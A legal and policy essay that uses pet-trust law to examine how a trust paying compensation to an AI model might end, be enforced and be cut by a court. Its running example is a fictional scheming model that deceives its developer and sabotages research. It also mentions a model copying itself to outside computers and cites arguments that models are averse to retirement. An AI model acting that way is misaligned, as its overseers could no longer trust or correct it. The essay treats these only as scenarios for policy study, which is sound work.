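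The developer would normally choose when to retire the model, so if the trust lasted only until then, the developer could end a trust it had promised to fund. CoCo-Q, a fictional scheming model that expects a newer model to replace it, would have little reason to accept a deal if its trust ended when the replacement arrived.

Establishing when the last copy has stopped running for good is harder, because the model may have no copies running between one request and the next, and a company can start a new one years later. The statute would have to specify a period, such as five years in which nobody runs the model. An outside enforcer might still not know about copies that the company's researchers use.

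If a model's weights were public, it might be impossible to determine when the trust ended, because anyone with suitable hardware could keep a copy running without telling anyone. In October 2026, a GPT-4o supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights and adopt an archiving policy for retired models, 量子位 reports.

**Deletion of the weights** is the closest equivalent to an animal's death, because nobody can run the model again once every copy is gone. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models in significant internal use, which could include a model like CoCo-Q used inside the company. Mowshowitz thought this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs (*Anthropic Commits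 To Model Weight Preservation*).

Anthropic has since gone a little further for Claude Opus 3 by keeping it available after retirement, as *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains, but it did not promise to do the same for other models. In late November 2026, Anthropic still referred to the 2025 commitment in its list of retirements and said it hoped to make past models publicly available again.

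Under that commitment, a trust that ends when the model's weights are deleted could last as long as Anthropic does. But there may be good reasons to break the commitment. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines a model whose capabilities are so dangerous that the company has to shut it down at once. Keeping its weights might be reckless, because someone could steal them or the model could copy itself to outside computers.

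The more dangerous the abilities an AI reveals in a confession, the stronger the developer's reason to delete it. If deletion also ended the trust, an AI that confessed fully could lose its payment.

People concerned about AI welfare disagree about which of these events matters to a model. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to retirement itself and argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to it, though newer ones much less so. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* welcomes Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights as a precedent but doubts that preservation does much for a model directly.

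A compensation trust does not depend on settling that disagreement, because its purpose can outlast the model. A pet trust pays for care that a dead animal no longer needs, but a worker's earned wages are still owed if the worker dies before payday. If an AI asked for a donation to a cause it favours, the trustee could make the donation after the model's weights were gone. Only some payments, such as computing time, require the model to exist.

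### One trust, several end dates

Suppose Anthropic had put the $4,000 from the Claude 3 Opus test in trust for the model on January 1, 2025. Anthropic released the model, which it now calls Claude Opus 3, in March 2024 and retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying subscribers and to software developers who ask for access.

| What ends the trust | End date | Length of the trust |
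|---|---|---|
| **Withdrawal from service** | January 5, 2026 | One year and four days |
| **End of the last running copy** | Unknown; the model kept running after its retirement | More than a year |
| **Deletion of the weights** | Unknown; not while Anthropic exists, if it keeps its promise | Possibly many decades |
| **21-year limit** | January 1, 2046 | 21 years |
| **Arizona's 90-year limit** | January 1, 2115 | 90 years |

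Even the earliest date is open to argument, because a judge might decide that a model is still in service if subscribers can use it, whatever the company calls it.

A statute could end the trust at one of these events or after a fixed period, whichever came first, as New York's old pet law did. If the statute used deletion and a 21-year limit, this trust would end by 2046. If it used withdrawal instead, the trust would end about 20 years before the limit applied.

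### Whether 21 years is long enough

For a payment like the $4,000, 21 years is long enough, since the researchers could donate the money as soon as the test was over. It may be too short for Stastny and colleagues' foundation, which would wait for a stable society and better tools for judging the AI. If a developer funded a trust for CoCo-Q in March 2028, a 21-year term would end in March 2049. The tools might well exist by then, but nobody can predict when society will be stable.

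The New York bar association's point about trusts that begin during the owner's lifetime also applies here. A developer might fund a trust early to make its promises more believable. If the AI cooperated five years later, only 16 years would remain to judge and pay it.

The risk of running out of time could prevent a deal. In Forethought's example, a risk-averse AI that sees a 60% chance of payment would cooperate for about $180. If it also sees a 20% chance that the judgment will come too late, its overall chance of payment falls to 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, and no sum would persuade it to cooperate. An AI that started at 90% would fall to 72% and still accept, but it would want about $119 instead of $81.

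A longer term reduces this risk, though an impatient AI may not value it much. At the 10% yearly discount rate in the same example, $1,000 paid in 21 years is worth about $135 today, and $1,000 paid in 90 years is worth about 19 cents. Investment returns would offset some of this loss if the trust passed them on to the AI. Arizona's 90-year term would be most useful to a patient AI, or for a judgment that came only slightly late.

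Evidence of the AI's conduct has to last as long as the trust's money. Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of retiring models, its interviews with them, and a report on each one's deployment. It does not mention logs of the models' work in that promise, though these would probably be the best evidence of whether an AI like CoCo-Q had stopped sabotaging research. It also does not guarantee that anything will be preserved after the company closes. If a developer failed in year ten, a separate trust could still have the money, but the trustee could not tell whether the AI had earned it without having kept its own copies of the records.

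An AI compensation trust would work better if it ended when the trustee has paid in full, or when the people judging the AI decide that it broke the agreement. Under that rule, the developer could retire or even delete the model without cancelling the debt. In a state with a 21-year limit, the trust document would have to specify where the money goes if nobody has reached a decision by then.

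## Who can enforce the trust

A 90-year term is of little use to an AI if nobody can make the trustee pay. Daniel, the grandson in the earlier example, could sue the bank that held his school money. A dog or an AI cannot sue, so sections 408 and 409 provide for another person to enforce the trust. But section 409, the one likely to cover an AI, does not say who can ask a court to appoint that person.

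### How an enforcer gets the job

A court appoints an enforcer only if the settlor has not. This suits most pet owners, who know better than a judge which of their friends would protect the pet's interests. But if the owner chooses badly, someone must have the named enforcer removed before the court can appoint a better one.

Under section 408, anyone interested in the animal's welfare can ask the court to appoint someone to enforce the trust or to remove an appointed enforcer. The official comment in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes adds that the court should choose an enforcer who has shown such an interest.

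This rule comes from guardianship law. If an elderly man's guardian stops paying his nursing home, his niece can go to court for him, even though none of the money is hers. Section 408 gives a similar right to people who care about a dog's welfare, but it doesn't require the supervision that usually comes with guardianship, such as regular reports to the court.

Some states let more people ask for an enforcer. The New York State Senate's *Trusts for pets* allows any individual or a trustee to apply, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Trusts for domestic or pet animals* allows any individual to do so. Neither statute requires the applicant to have an interest in the animal's welfare.

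A judge could fill the gap in section 409 by following section 408, but an opponent could cite the official comment, which grants standing (the right to bring a case) to people interested in an animal's welfare "if the trust is created for the care of an animal". An AI-welfare group could cite the Code's general rule that a court can step in when an interested person asks, but it would have to persuade the judge that concern for an AI makes it an interested person.

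Concern for the AI's welfare may be the wrong test for who can enforce the trust. If an AI asked for its payment to go to malaria research, the donation would do nothing for the AI's welfare. The charity expecting the money would have a more obvious reason to go to court than someone concerned with the AI's welfare.

Two states have instead added to the list of enforcers. Counsel Stack's *New Hampshire Statutes* shows that a trustee, trust advisor or trust protector can enforce a purpose trust there. The trust document empowers advisors and protectors to guide or oversee the trustee. Wyoming's version, on FindLaw, adds advisors and protectors but not trustees. Since the developer would write the document, it would probably choose these people too. Letting a trustee enforce the trust helps only if there is more than one, because a sole trustee would have to sue itself.

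### What the enforcer can ask of the trustee

Section 110 of the Code treats an enforcer as a qualified beneficiary, a category that roughly covers people who can receive money from a trust now or would receive it if the trust ended today. West Virginia's version of the section, *Others treated as qualified beneficiaries*, covers enforcers under both section 408 and section 409, so the enforcer of a trust for an AI would have the same rights as the enforcer of a trust for a dog.

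The enforcer is entitled to notice if the trustee resigns, moves the trust's administration to another state, or splits the trust or combines it with another. The enforcer can also receive the trustee's annual report, although the model text lets a settlor waive the reporting requirement. If the trustee resigns and the trust document names no successor, the qualified beneficiaries can agree on one without going to court, and the enforcer takes part in the decision.

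The right to consent could also be used against an AI. Under section 411 of the Code, the settlor and all the beneficiaries can agree to end a non-charitable trust, even if that defeats its purpose. A developer might argue that an enforcer with a beneficiary's rights can give the necessary consent. A court should be reluctant to accept this argument, because the enforcer's job is to see that the trustee carries out the trust. The trust document could remove the doubt by denying the enforcer any power to agree to end the trust early.

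The enforcer's consent also matters when a trustee wants to rewrite a pet trust. Under the Uniform Trust Decanting Act, another model law, a trustee with enough discretion can move the property into a new trust with different terms. The commentary published by the Maine Legislature gives the example of Double Trouble, a husky whose trust keeps her in a house in Alaska. She is ageing, her vet advises a warmer climate, and her caretaker, Joan, wants to look after her in Hawaii. The trustee can change the trust to allow the move if the enforcer agrees in writing. Even then, the trustee cannot make Joan a beneficiary or give half the money to charity while the dog is alive.

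That rule covers only animals, which the commentary describes as multicell living organisms that feed on organic matter. Without it, the act is hard to apply to a trust with no beneficiary. If the company storing an AI's weights closed and the trust document did not provide for a replacement, the trustee would probably have to ask a court to change the terms.

### The chimpanzees' trust

In 2000, Beyer found only one reported case that cited the Probate Code's pet-trust section. It concerned five chimpanzees in Washington State widely known for their skill in American Sign Language. Roger Fouts and the other trustees held money for the chimpanzees in a trust dated October 9, 1997, which they had set up under New York's pet-trust statute. They asked the Surrogate's Court in Nassau County, New York, to let them move the trust to Washington.

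The trustees also wanted a guardian ad litem for the chimpanzees. New York courts can appoint one to represent a person who is unable to protect their own interests in a lawsuit. The trustees argued that the chimpanzees should qualify as "persons under a disability", a legal category that includes young children.

The court decided the request on July 10, 1998, replacing its March order. According to FindLaw's *In re Roger Fouts, et al*, the court declined to rule on whether a chimpanzee could be a person, because the pet-trust statute provided "an adequate alternative remedy". The legislature had intended someone other than the trustee to protect the animals, and the court thought that an enforcer "presumably performs the same function as a guardian ad litem". The court thought it was too early to decide an enforcer's exact duties.

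The court then ordered that formal notice of the case be sent to the state's Attorney General, who represented charitable interests in the trust, and to Jay Pomerantz, who would receive legal papers for the chimpanzees. The order required Pomerantz only to receive the papers and submit an affidavit, though Beyer describes this as the appointment of an enforcer. The trustees had proposed him. Nothing in the opinion suggests they chose badly, but a less honest trustee might propose someone unlikely to object.

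*Fouts* could help an AI in Idaho or Utah, where the law denies AI systems personhood. A judge there could follow its reasoning and appoint an enforcer without deciding what an AI is. The case would be less useful in New York, where the statute that provided for the chimpanzees' enforcer does not cover AI.

Animal-rights lawyers have since tried to use the same statute to establish legal personhood for animals. In the 2015 New York case *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley*, about two chimpanzees called Hercules and Leo, the Nonhuman Rights Project argued that New York recognises some animals as legal persons by letting owners name them as trust beneficiaries. The court denied the group's petition. Steven Wise, the group's founder, also relies on Connecticut's pet-trust statute in *The Struggle for the Legal Rights of Nonhuman Animals Begins*.

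Supporters of an AI trust would do better to avoid that argument. If benefiting from a trust made an AI a person, a state that bars AI personhood would have a reason to strike down the trust. *Fouts* supports the safer position that a court can protect a non-human's interests without making it a person.

### Noticing a breach

An enforcer can act only after someone notices a problem. According to a story from San Francisco, a woman left her black cat to her housekeeper, along with a trust to pay for its care. Officials became suspicious because the cat's reported ages did not add up. They discovered that the original cat had died long before and that the housekeeper had replaced it twice to keep the payments coming.

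The evidence for this story is thin. Beyer took it from a 1999 newspaper article, which relayed a conversation between a lawyer and a former president of the San Francisco Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Glassman, in *Making Pet Trusts Instruments of Settlors and Not of Courts*, adds that the housekeeper was also the trustee. If so, she controlled the money, looked after the cat and reported on its condition, so nobody else had a regular reason to check.

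Beyer suggests that owners have their pets microchipped, though a determined caretaker could move the chip to another animal. Keeping a sample of the pet's DNA and comparing it with new samples is more reliable. He also recommends that the trustee visit the caretaker's home at random times, so the caretaker cannot prepare by giving the animal extra food or attention.

Checking that a model's weights have not changed is easier. The trustee can record a hash, a short string of characters computed from the weights file. If a later copy has the same hash, it is almost certainly the same model. But a matching hash does not prove that the developer ran the model for the hours the trust paid for.

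Financial records would help with enforcement, but many pet-trust trustees do not have to produce them. Under the Probate Code's version of the pet-trust statute, the trustee does not have to file reports, prepare regular accounts or even keep the pet's money separate, unless the court or the trust document requires it. Beyer explains that these relaxed rules encourage people to serve as trustees. The Code applies the same rules to other purpose trusts, so they could cover an AI's trust.

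| Statute | Who can ask a court to appoint an enforcer | Regular accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **Section 408** | Anyone interested in the animal's welfare | Annual report available to the enforcer, unless waived |
| **Section 409** | Not specified | Same |
| **Uniform Probate Code** | Any individual | Not required by default |
| **Illinois pet trusts** | Any individual | Not required by default |
| **New York pet trusts** | Any individual, or a trustee | No special rule |

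In 2010, Glassman counted ten states whose pet-trust laws copied the Probate Code's section word for word. But her list includes New York, which left out the accounting rule, and Colorado, which Beyer says applied all the normal trust rules to pet trusts.

The Uniform Trust Code does better, but its annual report is useful only if someone who wants the money spent on the trust's purpose reads it. If a trust has no enforcer, the report may go only to the people who would receive any leftover money, and they benefit when the trustee spends less. In an AI's trust, the developer could be the one who receives the leftover money.

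Even a full account can be hard to judge. In *Matter of Rogers*, a 1966 Arizona case that Beyer describes, a lawyer had to arrange care for a dead client's two dogs. He paid his son $300 a month to look after one of them, and charged for a washing machine for the dog's bedding and a car costing more than $5,000. The court thought most of the spending was a matter of opinion but found the car excessive, partly because it was also used for family picnics and vacations. It suspended the lawyer from practice for 60 days.

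An AI's trustee could similarly overspend by buying computing time from a company the trustee owns. An enforcer would need enough technical knowledge to tell whether the price was fair and whether the AI had any use for that much computing time.

### An enforcer who does not object

Enforcement also requires someone willing to act. In *In re Estate of McNeill*, another case in Beyer's article, an owner left $25 a week for each of her two dogs and her cat. The trial court held the trust void under the rule against perpetuities, and her chosen caretakers did not appeal. Another party appealed on other grounds but conceded that the trust was void, so the higher court did not consider whether it could be saved, and the money went to animal charities.

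An enforcer could have appealed on the animals' behalf, but going to court takes time and money. Neither section 408 nor section 409 provides for paying enforcers. A court may later order the trust to cover an enforcer's legal costs, but the enforcer has to start the case without knowing whether the court will do so.

The choice of enforcer is a bigger problem for an AI than for a pet. Most pet trusts begin when the owner dies, so the enforcer rarely has to oppose the person who chose them. An AI's developer may still be in business and may recover whatever the trust does not spend. The wording of section 409 does not stop the developer from naming one of its own lawyers as enforcer.

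Because the trust document would then name an enforcer, section 409 would give the court no express power to appoint another. A challenger could not use section 408's removal rule and would have to rely on the court's general powers over trusts. The same problem would arise if an independent enforcer lost interest.

Another model law, the Uniform Directed Trust Act, makes an enforcer named in the trust document a "trust director". The commentary in the Maine Legislature's *LD 1468* explains that the act gives directors fiduciary duties, or legal duties to act faithfully and carefully for others. A commentator on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, notes that the act does not specify to whom a pet trust's enforcer would owe these duties. Neither an animal nor an AI could sue over a breach.

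A developer could make its promise more believable by choosing an enforcer that does not depend on it for money or work. The Code lets any "person" serve, which includes organisations, so the enforcer could be a charity concerned with AI welfare. An organisation could also outlast any individual, which would be useful in a state with a 90-year term. New York, Illinois and the Probate Code require an individual, so a trust under those laws would need a list of successors.

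Beyer suggests that if the trust document leaves any unspent money to a charity, the state's attorney general may also have a reason to investigate a trustee who misuses the funds. The charity would be a less reliable overseer, because it would receive more if the trustee spent less on the animal or the AI.

### How an AI could complain

An AI may be able to explain what has gone wrong far better than an animal can. The court in *Fouts* noted that the chimpanzees knew sign language but did not say whether anyone had asked them about moving their trust. A model could read its trust document and write a detailed complaint, but it could not file the complaint in court and would have to get it to a person who could.

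Suppose CoCo-Q's trust pays the developer $50,000 a year for computing time so the model can think over its values, but the developer uses the time for something else. The bank's annual report shows the payment, and the enforcer sees nothing wrong. As with the housekeeper and the cat, the payments look normal, but the intended beneficiary gets nothing.

CoCo-Q might not know. Many models remember nothing between conversations, and the developer decides what records they see. If CoCo-Q found out and complained during its work, the developer's staff could choose not to pass the message on, or train the model to stop raising the subject.

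Neither section 110 nor section 409 would prevent this. The trustee must give the enforcer information, but the developer, as settlor, has no similar duty. A court could order the developer to produce its records during a lawsuit, but the enforcer would first need a reason to sue.

Pet owners can avoid much of this problem by leaving the animal to the trustee, as Beyer recommends. The trustee then gives the animal to the caretaker the owner chose, and the trust document can require regular inspections. A developer could give a trustee a copy of the model's weights, but might refuse because they could be stolen. In that case, the enforcer would need a separate agreement with the developer that guaranteed private conversations with the model and access to records of its work.

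The model would also have to believe that the enforcer was real and not part of a test. A developer that followed Forethought's draft honesty policy could use the policy's tags for guaranteed statements when introducing the enforcer to the model.

Unlike a dog, CoCo-Q might lie about a missed payment, as it has already deceived the company about its work. The enforcer would need to compare CoCo-Q's complaint with the computing records before taking the trustee to court.

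## The court's power to cut an overfunded trust

Even with an honest trustee and an alert enforcer, a trust can lose money that its settlor meant it to keep, because the excess-funds clause in sections 408 and 409 lets a court decide that the trust holds more than it needs and give the surplus to someone else.

Suppose Nora's will leaves a bank $60,000 in trust for her dog, Biscuit. An animal shelter will get whatever remains when Biscuit dies. The rest of Nora's estate goes to her brother, Paul.

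### From petition to payment

Someone has to ask a court to act, and neither the Trust Code nor the older Probate Code specifies who can. Section 410 of the Trust Code lets trustees and beneficiaries ask for several kinds of changes to a trust, but the text published by the Kansas Judicial Council does not list the excess-funds clauses among them. In the cases below, the request came from people who managed the money or hoped to receive it. Nora's bank could ask, and so could Paul or the shelter, whichever would get the surplus. Biscuit's enforcer would be the obvious person to object.

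The judge then has to decide what Nora wanted the money to do and how much that costs. If she wanted Biscuit to have ordinary food and a yearly check-up, the judge adds up the cost of those. If she also wanted a daily dog walker, the judge should include the walker's wages, even though a dog can live on less, because the clause requires the judge to compare the fund with the settlor's intended use.

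If the fund is larger than the cost of the pet's care, the trustee pays out the difference and the trust continues with the rest. In Glassman's example, a court finds that a pet with a $100,000 trust needs only $70,000, so the trustee pays out the other $30,000 while the pet is still alive.

### "Exceeds" and "substantially exceeds"

Under the Probate Code, a court "may reduce" the property transferred to a trust if it "substantially exceeds" the amount required. Utah Code's *Honorary trusts* (1998) uses this wording. The Trust Code dropped "substantially", so a court can act on any surplus. If Biscuit's care required $57,000, a court applying the Probate Code would probably leave Nora's $60,000 trust alone, while a court applying the Trust Code could release the other $3,000.

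Under the Probate Code, a judge who finds a substantial surplus can still decline to reduce the trust, but under the Trust Code, property not required for the intended use "must be distributed". The committee that drafted Kansas's version of the Trust Code changed "must" to "may" in sections 408 and 409.

A third difference could matter for a long-lasting trust. The Probate Code refers to the property the owner transferred, which suggests that a court should look at the original gift. The Trust Code refers to the value of the trust property, so a fund that was the right size at the start might become excessive if its investments grow.

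Glassman saw no difference in how judges analyse the two clauses and found no record of why the drafters removed "substantially". But few reported cases apply either clause, so the wording may still matter in a close case.

### Who receives the surplus

Both codes let the settlor decide where a surplus goes. If the trust document doesn't cover this, the Probate Code sends the surplus to whoever receives the rest of the estate under the will, or to the settlor's heirs if there is no such person. The Trust Code returns it to the settlor or, if the settlor is dead, to the settlor's successors in interest. Those successors are the beneficiaries under the will or, if no will provision applies, the heirs, according to the official comment in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes.

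The comment traces this default to the resulting trust, the common-law rule that returned money to an owner's estate when an honorary trust could not use it. Under that rule, Marie Holzmann's $25,000 went back to her estate after her family had her Irish setters put down.

Nora's will leaves the remaining money to the shelter when Biscuit dies, but it doesn't say who gets a surplus that a court finds while he is alive. The Probate Code applies the same rule to both, so the shelter would receive the surplus. The Trust Code is less clear. Paul could argue that the gift to the shelter takes effect only at Biscuit's death, and that the will gives Paul any surplus found before then.

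The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Validity of trust providing for care of one or more animals* (2001) avoids this argument by giving the surplus to whoever would have received the property if the trust had ended that day. In Nora's case, the surplus goes to the shelter.

Massachusetts gives the animal more protection. The Massachusetts General Court's *Trust for care of an animal* lets a court reduce the trust only if the surplus is substantial and the court finds that the reduction will have no substantial adverse impact on the animal's "care, maintenance, health or appearance".

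| Version | What the court must find | What happens to the surplus | Who gets it if the trust document is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probate Code** | A substantial surplus | Court may remove it | Those who take the rest of the estate under the will, then heirs |
| **Trust Code** | Any surplus | Trustee must distribute it | Settlor if living, otherwise successors in interest |
| **Kansas draft** | Any surplus | Trustee may distribute it | Same as the Trust Code |
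| **Massachusetts** | A substantial surplus and no substantial harm to the animal | Court may remove it | Settlor if living, then those who take the rest of the estate under the will, then heirs |
| **Nevada** | More than the animal's care requires | Trustee must distribute it | Whoever would take if the trust ended that day |

### Calculating the surplus

No version of the clause gives a formula, but the calculation a judge needs is simple:

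surplus = fund − present value of yearly care over the expected life − reserve

The present value of a future bill is the amount the trust needs today to pay it. If the trust earns 4% a year, it needs about $2,404 today to pay a $2,500 bill due in one year, and about $1,900 to pay the same bill due in seven years. The reserve covers costs that nobody can predict.

With a fund of F dollars, care costing c dollars at the end of each year, an expected life of n years, an interest rate r and a reserve R, the surplus S is

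S = F − c × [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)] / r − R

Suppose Biscuit costs $2,500 a year and will probably live another seven years. The trust earns 4% after fees, and the judge wants a $5,000 reserve. Seven years of care has a present value of $15,005, so

S = $60,000 − $15,005 − $5,000 = $39,995

The judge could release about two-thirds of the fund. But seven years is only an estimate, and if it is typical for a dog like Biscuit, about half of such dogs will live longer. Biscuit might also develop an illness that adds $3,000 a year from the third year on.

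| What happens to Biscuit | Present value of care | Reserve | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lives seven years in good health** | $15,005 | $5,000 | $39,995 |
| **Lives twelve years in good health** | $23,463 | $5,000 | $31,537 |
| **Lives seven years, ill from the third** | $27,353 | $5,000 | $27,647 |
| **Lives twelve years, ill from the third** | $45,960 | $5,000 | $9,040 |

If the judge releases $39,995 and Biscuit stays healthy but lives twelve years, the trust will run out of money around the end of the tenth year, having spent the emergency reserve on ordinary care. If he becomes ill, the money will run out much sooner.

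Rising prices also increase the amount a trust needs, especially for long-lived animals. If the cost of care rises by 2% a year, the present value of Biscuit's seven years of care goes up by about $1,200. For a parrot with the same starting costs and 60 years to live, it goes up by about $31,000.

In *Stewart Estate* (1979), a Pennsylvania court left little room for error in funding the care of a dead woman's three cats. According to Aflatooni, the owner had left about $76,000 for the cats, one aged fourteen and two aged thirteen. Judge Taxis considered a request to set aside $5,000 for them and pay several other gifts early. The court approved the $5,000, based on the cost of food and a caretaker's fee of $75 a month.

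Aflatooni estimates that the cats cost $1,287 a year in total, so $5,000 would have lasted a little under four years without interest. He considers this adequate for cats that usually live 12 to 15 years, but notes that a cat can live to 21 or more. On his figures, keeping one of the younger cats until 21 would have cost $1,029 a year, or $8,232 over eight years. A small part of the roughly $71,000 that the court removed would have covered this risk.

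Petitioners make similar calculations today. In the New York case *Matter of Abels*, a petitioner based a figure on some cats' life expectancy and their caretaker's monthly costs.

### Cuts before the statutes

Judges were limiting gifts for animals and graves long before the Probate Code. The encyclopedia entry *Honorary Trust* says that some states allow "reasonable sums" for specific animals. The *Restatement of Trusts* had a harsher rule for larger gifts than reducing them to an amount that still covers the animal's care. As Judge Eppinger described the rule in the 1974 Pennsylvania case *Lyon Estate*, a person who received an excessive sum for a non-charitable purpose had no power to spend it on that purpose.

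Pennsylvania judges first developed the milder approach in cases about trusts for graves, which a state statute allowed. In a case that reached the Superior Court of Pennsylvania (1936), a will left $2,000 for the upkeep of a burial plot. An auditor found that $600 was adequate but awarded the full $2,000 anyway, and a lower court would not call the sum unreasonable. Susan Leber, who would share in any money the plot did not need, appealed. Eppinger later listed her case among six in which Pennsylvania courts had reduced a grave fund to the amount its purpose required.

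*Lyon Estate* applied the same approach to animals. Florence Lyon died in June 1973, leaving four horses, six dogs and an estate worth more than $1.4 million. Her will kept much of the estate for the animals and gave it to Princeton University after they died. One dog soon died or disappeared, and the other nine animals were living on a 560-acre farm.

Lyon's executors and Princeton asked the court how much they had to hold back for the animals. The estate was earning $40,000 to $50,000 a year, but the animals needed only five acres, a $22,000 shelter and $5,000 a year. The animals' life expectancies ranged from one to 20 years. Eppinger's opinion does not mention anyone appearing on their behalf.

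Eppinger held that the gift was an honorary trust, which the executors were willing to carry out. He thought Lyon had misjudged what the animals would cost and would not have wanted to tie up her whole estate for them. He gave the executors three choices:

- Pay the Antietam Humane Society to care for the animals, with $150,000 held back to provide the income.
- Keep five acres, spend up to $25,000 on a building and hold back $125,000.
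- Give Princeton everything at once, if it agreed to look after the animals for life.

Under either of the first two choices, Princeton would receive the rest of the money immediately. It would receive what remained of the reserve when the last animal died or after 21 years, whichever came first.

Eppinger's reserve was cautious. At 4%, $125,000 earns $5,000 a year, so the interest alone could pay for the animals' care indefinitely. Paying for 20 years of care by gradually spending the fund would have taken only about $68,000. Under the same approach, a court would not cut Biscuit's trust, because paying $2,500 a year from interest alone requires $62,500 and Nora left $60,000.

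Eppinger based the reduction on what he took to be Lyon's mistake. Section 415 of the Trust Code now lets courts rewrite a trust to correct a mistake, but only with clear and convincing evidence of both the mistake and what the settlor intended. The excess-funds clause does not require a mistake. Even if Nora knew exactly what Biscuit's care would cost and deliberately left three times as much, a court could still cut the excess.

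### Trusts that are too small

Section 414 of the Trust Code deals with the opposite problem, a trust that is too small. In the model text, a trustee can end a trust worth less than $50,000 if its value doesn't justify the cost of administering it. The trustee must first notify the qualified beneficiaries, who include the enforcer if it's a pet trust. The Kansas committee raised the limit to $100,000, which is also the limit in Utah Code's *Modification or termination of uneconomic trust*.

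A court can also end a trust of any size if its value doesn't justify the cost of running it, even if the settlor has forbidden termination. It can appoint a cheaper trustee instead. According to the official comment, ending a small trust is not always wise, because the trust may be protecting the money from mismanagement.

The excess-funds clause and section 414 differ mainly in where the money goes. Under the excess-funds clause, the animal usually loses the surplus permanently. When a trust ends under section 414, the trustee must distribute the money in a way that fits the trust's purposes. For a pet trust, according to the comment to section 408, the trustee or court must find another way to carry out those purposes. For example, Biscuit's trustee might give the money directly to his caretaker, with an agreement on how to spend it.

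A court's cut can lead the trustee to terminate the trust under section 414. At $60,000, Nora's trust is above the model text's $50,000 limit. If a court released $39,995, the remaining $20,005 would be well below it. A bank that charged $1,000 a year could then reasonably decide that the trust was too expensive to run. Nora could guard against this by requiring a court order before the trustee ends the trust, since the trustee's power to do so is only a default rule.

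### How many states have the clause

In 2010, Glassman counted 44 states with pet-trust statutes. She names eight whose statutes had no excess-funds clause: California, Colorado, Delaware, Georgia, Idaho, Oregon, Washington and Wisconsin. That leaves 36 states with the clause, although her conclusion gives the figure as 34.

Aflatooni's survey the following year largely matches Glassman's count but adds Oklahoma to the states without the clause. It also covers the Massachusetts and West Virginia statutes, which were too new for Glassman to include. Both let courts reduce a trust. Massachusetts and Hawaii allow a reduction only if it would not substantially harm the animal.

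Adding Massachusetts and West Virginia to Glassman's 36 and removing Oklahoma gives 37 states with the clause. The number could be as high as 41 if the later statutes of Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi and Minnesota all include it. It could also be different if other states have since added or repealed the clause.

Courts in a state without the clause may still be able to reduce a trust. California left the clause out when it made pet trusts fully enforceable in 2008. *For the Love of Dog* (Eastman, 2009) concludes that the law restricts judges' power to reduce a trust. But the same law lets a court make any other orders that help carry out the settlor's intent and the trust's purpose, and Colorado and Washington have similar wording. Aflatooni thinks courts might be able to use this power to reduce a trust, though none had tested the idea by 2011.

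### How Oregon dropped the clause

Oregon's first pet-trust statute, passed in 2001, had no clause letting a court remove excess funds. The next year, a committee began comparing the state's trust law with the Uniform Trust Code. The bill it drafted, Senate Bill 275, included such a clause. Glassman reports that the committee saw no reason to keep money in a pet trust if a judge could determine that the money was not needed.

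The Oregon Humane Society disagreed. Susan Gary, a law professor and one of the committee's chairs, told Glassman that the society came to a hearing in March 2005 and said it would testify against the bill unless the drafters removed the clause. They did, and the society did not testify.

A member of the committee explained the change to a House subcommittee that May, saying the clause took power from the pet owner and gave it to the court. The witness said that an owner with the mental capacity to create a trust should be able to put as much money in it as they liked, and that a judge should not be able to say, "We don't think the pet really needs this property." Both houses passed the bill, and the new law took effect on January 1, 2006.

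Oregon's example shows that a legislature can adopt the Uniform Trust Code without this clause. It is weaker evidence of whether the clause is a bad rule, because the drafters dropped it to avoid a fight over a much larger bill.

### Should courts have this power?

Glassman wants the uniform-law commissioners to delete the clause from both codes, and gives four reasons. The first is that people should be free to leave their property as they like. A parent can leave everything to one child, or make a gift conditional on the child not smoking, and a court has no authority to ask whether that is fair or reasonable. She sees no reason to treat a clear and lawful gift to a dog differently.

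Unlike a person who inherits more than they need, a pet can't spend the rest on something else, or refuse part of the gift and let it pass to the next person in line. Aflatooni suggests that the court in *Stewart Estate* in effect refused part of the gift on the cats' behalf, which also reduced the tax on money that was going to a college.

According to the official comment on section 413, a court can also partly end a charitable trust that holds more than its current purposes require. That surplus goes to other charitable purposes, but the surplus from a dog's trust may go to relatives who have no interest in dogs. Glassman's objection is therefore stronger against the rule on who gets the surplus by default than against the court's power to find one.

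She also argues that the owner knows best what the pet needs. This is convincing about the animal's food, toys and surroundings, but owners don't always know what these will cost over a lifetime. Eppinger thought the wording of Lyon's will suggested that Lyon might not have known what her animals cost or how large her estate was.

Glassman replies that a judge who cuts the amount is changing the trust's purpose, from the comfortable life the owner wanted to bare necessities. A judge can do that, but it would misuse the clause, which refers to the intended use. Still, the size of the gift cannot define the purpose by itself, because then no trust could be overfunded and the clause would have no effect.

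She also argues that the clause could discourage owners from creating pet trusts and encourage relatives to sue. She gives no figures on discouraged owners, but the incentive to sue is clearer. In *Lyon Estate*, Princeton stood to receive roughly $1 million up to 21 years early. Some lawyers already write documents that discourage such challenges, but Glassman objects that owners should not have to pay for drafting around a statute.

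Finally, Glassman thinks the clause reflects an outdated view of animals as property. Americans spent $17 billion on pets in 1994 and $45.5 billion in 2009, and many consider their pets family. A judge who finds pet trusts silly could use the clause to undermine one. But section 409 applies the same clause to trusts for other purposes, including the upkeep of graves, and Pennsylvania courts were reducing grave funds long before *Lyon Estate*. The rule seems to have more to do with the lack of a human beneficiary than with a view of animals as property.

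The main argument for the clause is that it frees idle money. It also fits the law's reluctance to let the dead control property for long periods, which is the policy behind the rule against perpetuities. Glassman answers that many states have relaxed or abolished that rule, and that most pet trusts last only five or ten years. The exact surplus will be known when the animal dies, but a judge who cuts the trust before then has to guess how much will be left over.

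She also points out that the two possible mistakes are not equally serious. If the judge leaves the $39,995 in the trust and Biscuit dies after seven years, the money will have grown to about $52,600 at 4%. The shelter has to wait, but it also gets the growth. If the judge releases the money and Biscuit outlives what remains in the trust, his caretaker has to pay for him, give him to a shelter or have him put down.

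For an ordinary dog or cat, this is a good reason to leave a moderate surplus in the trust. It is less persuasive for an estate like Lyon's, which earned at least eight times what the animals cost to keep. Keeping the whole estate in trust could have delayed Princeton's scholarships for 20 years without making the horses any better off.

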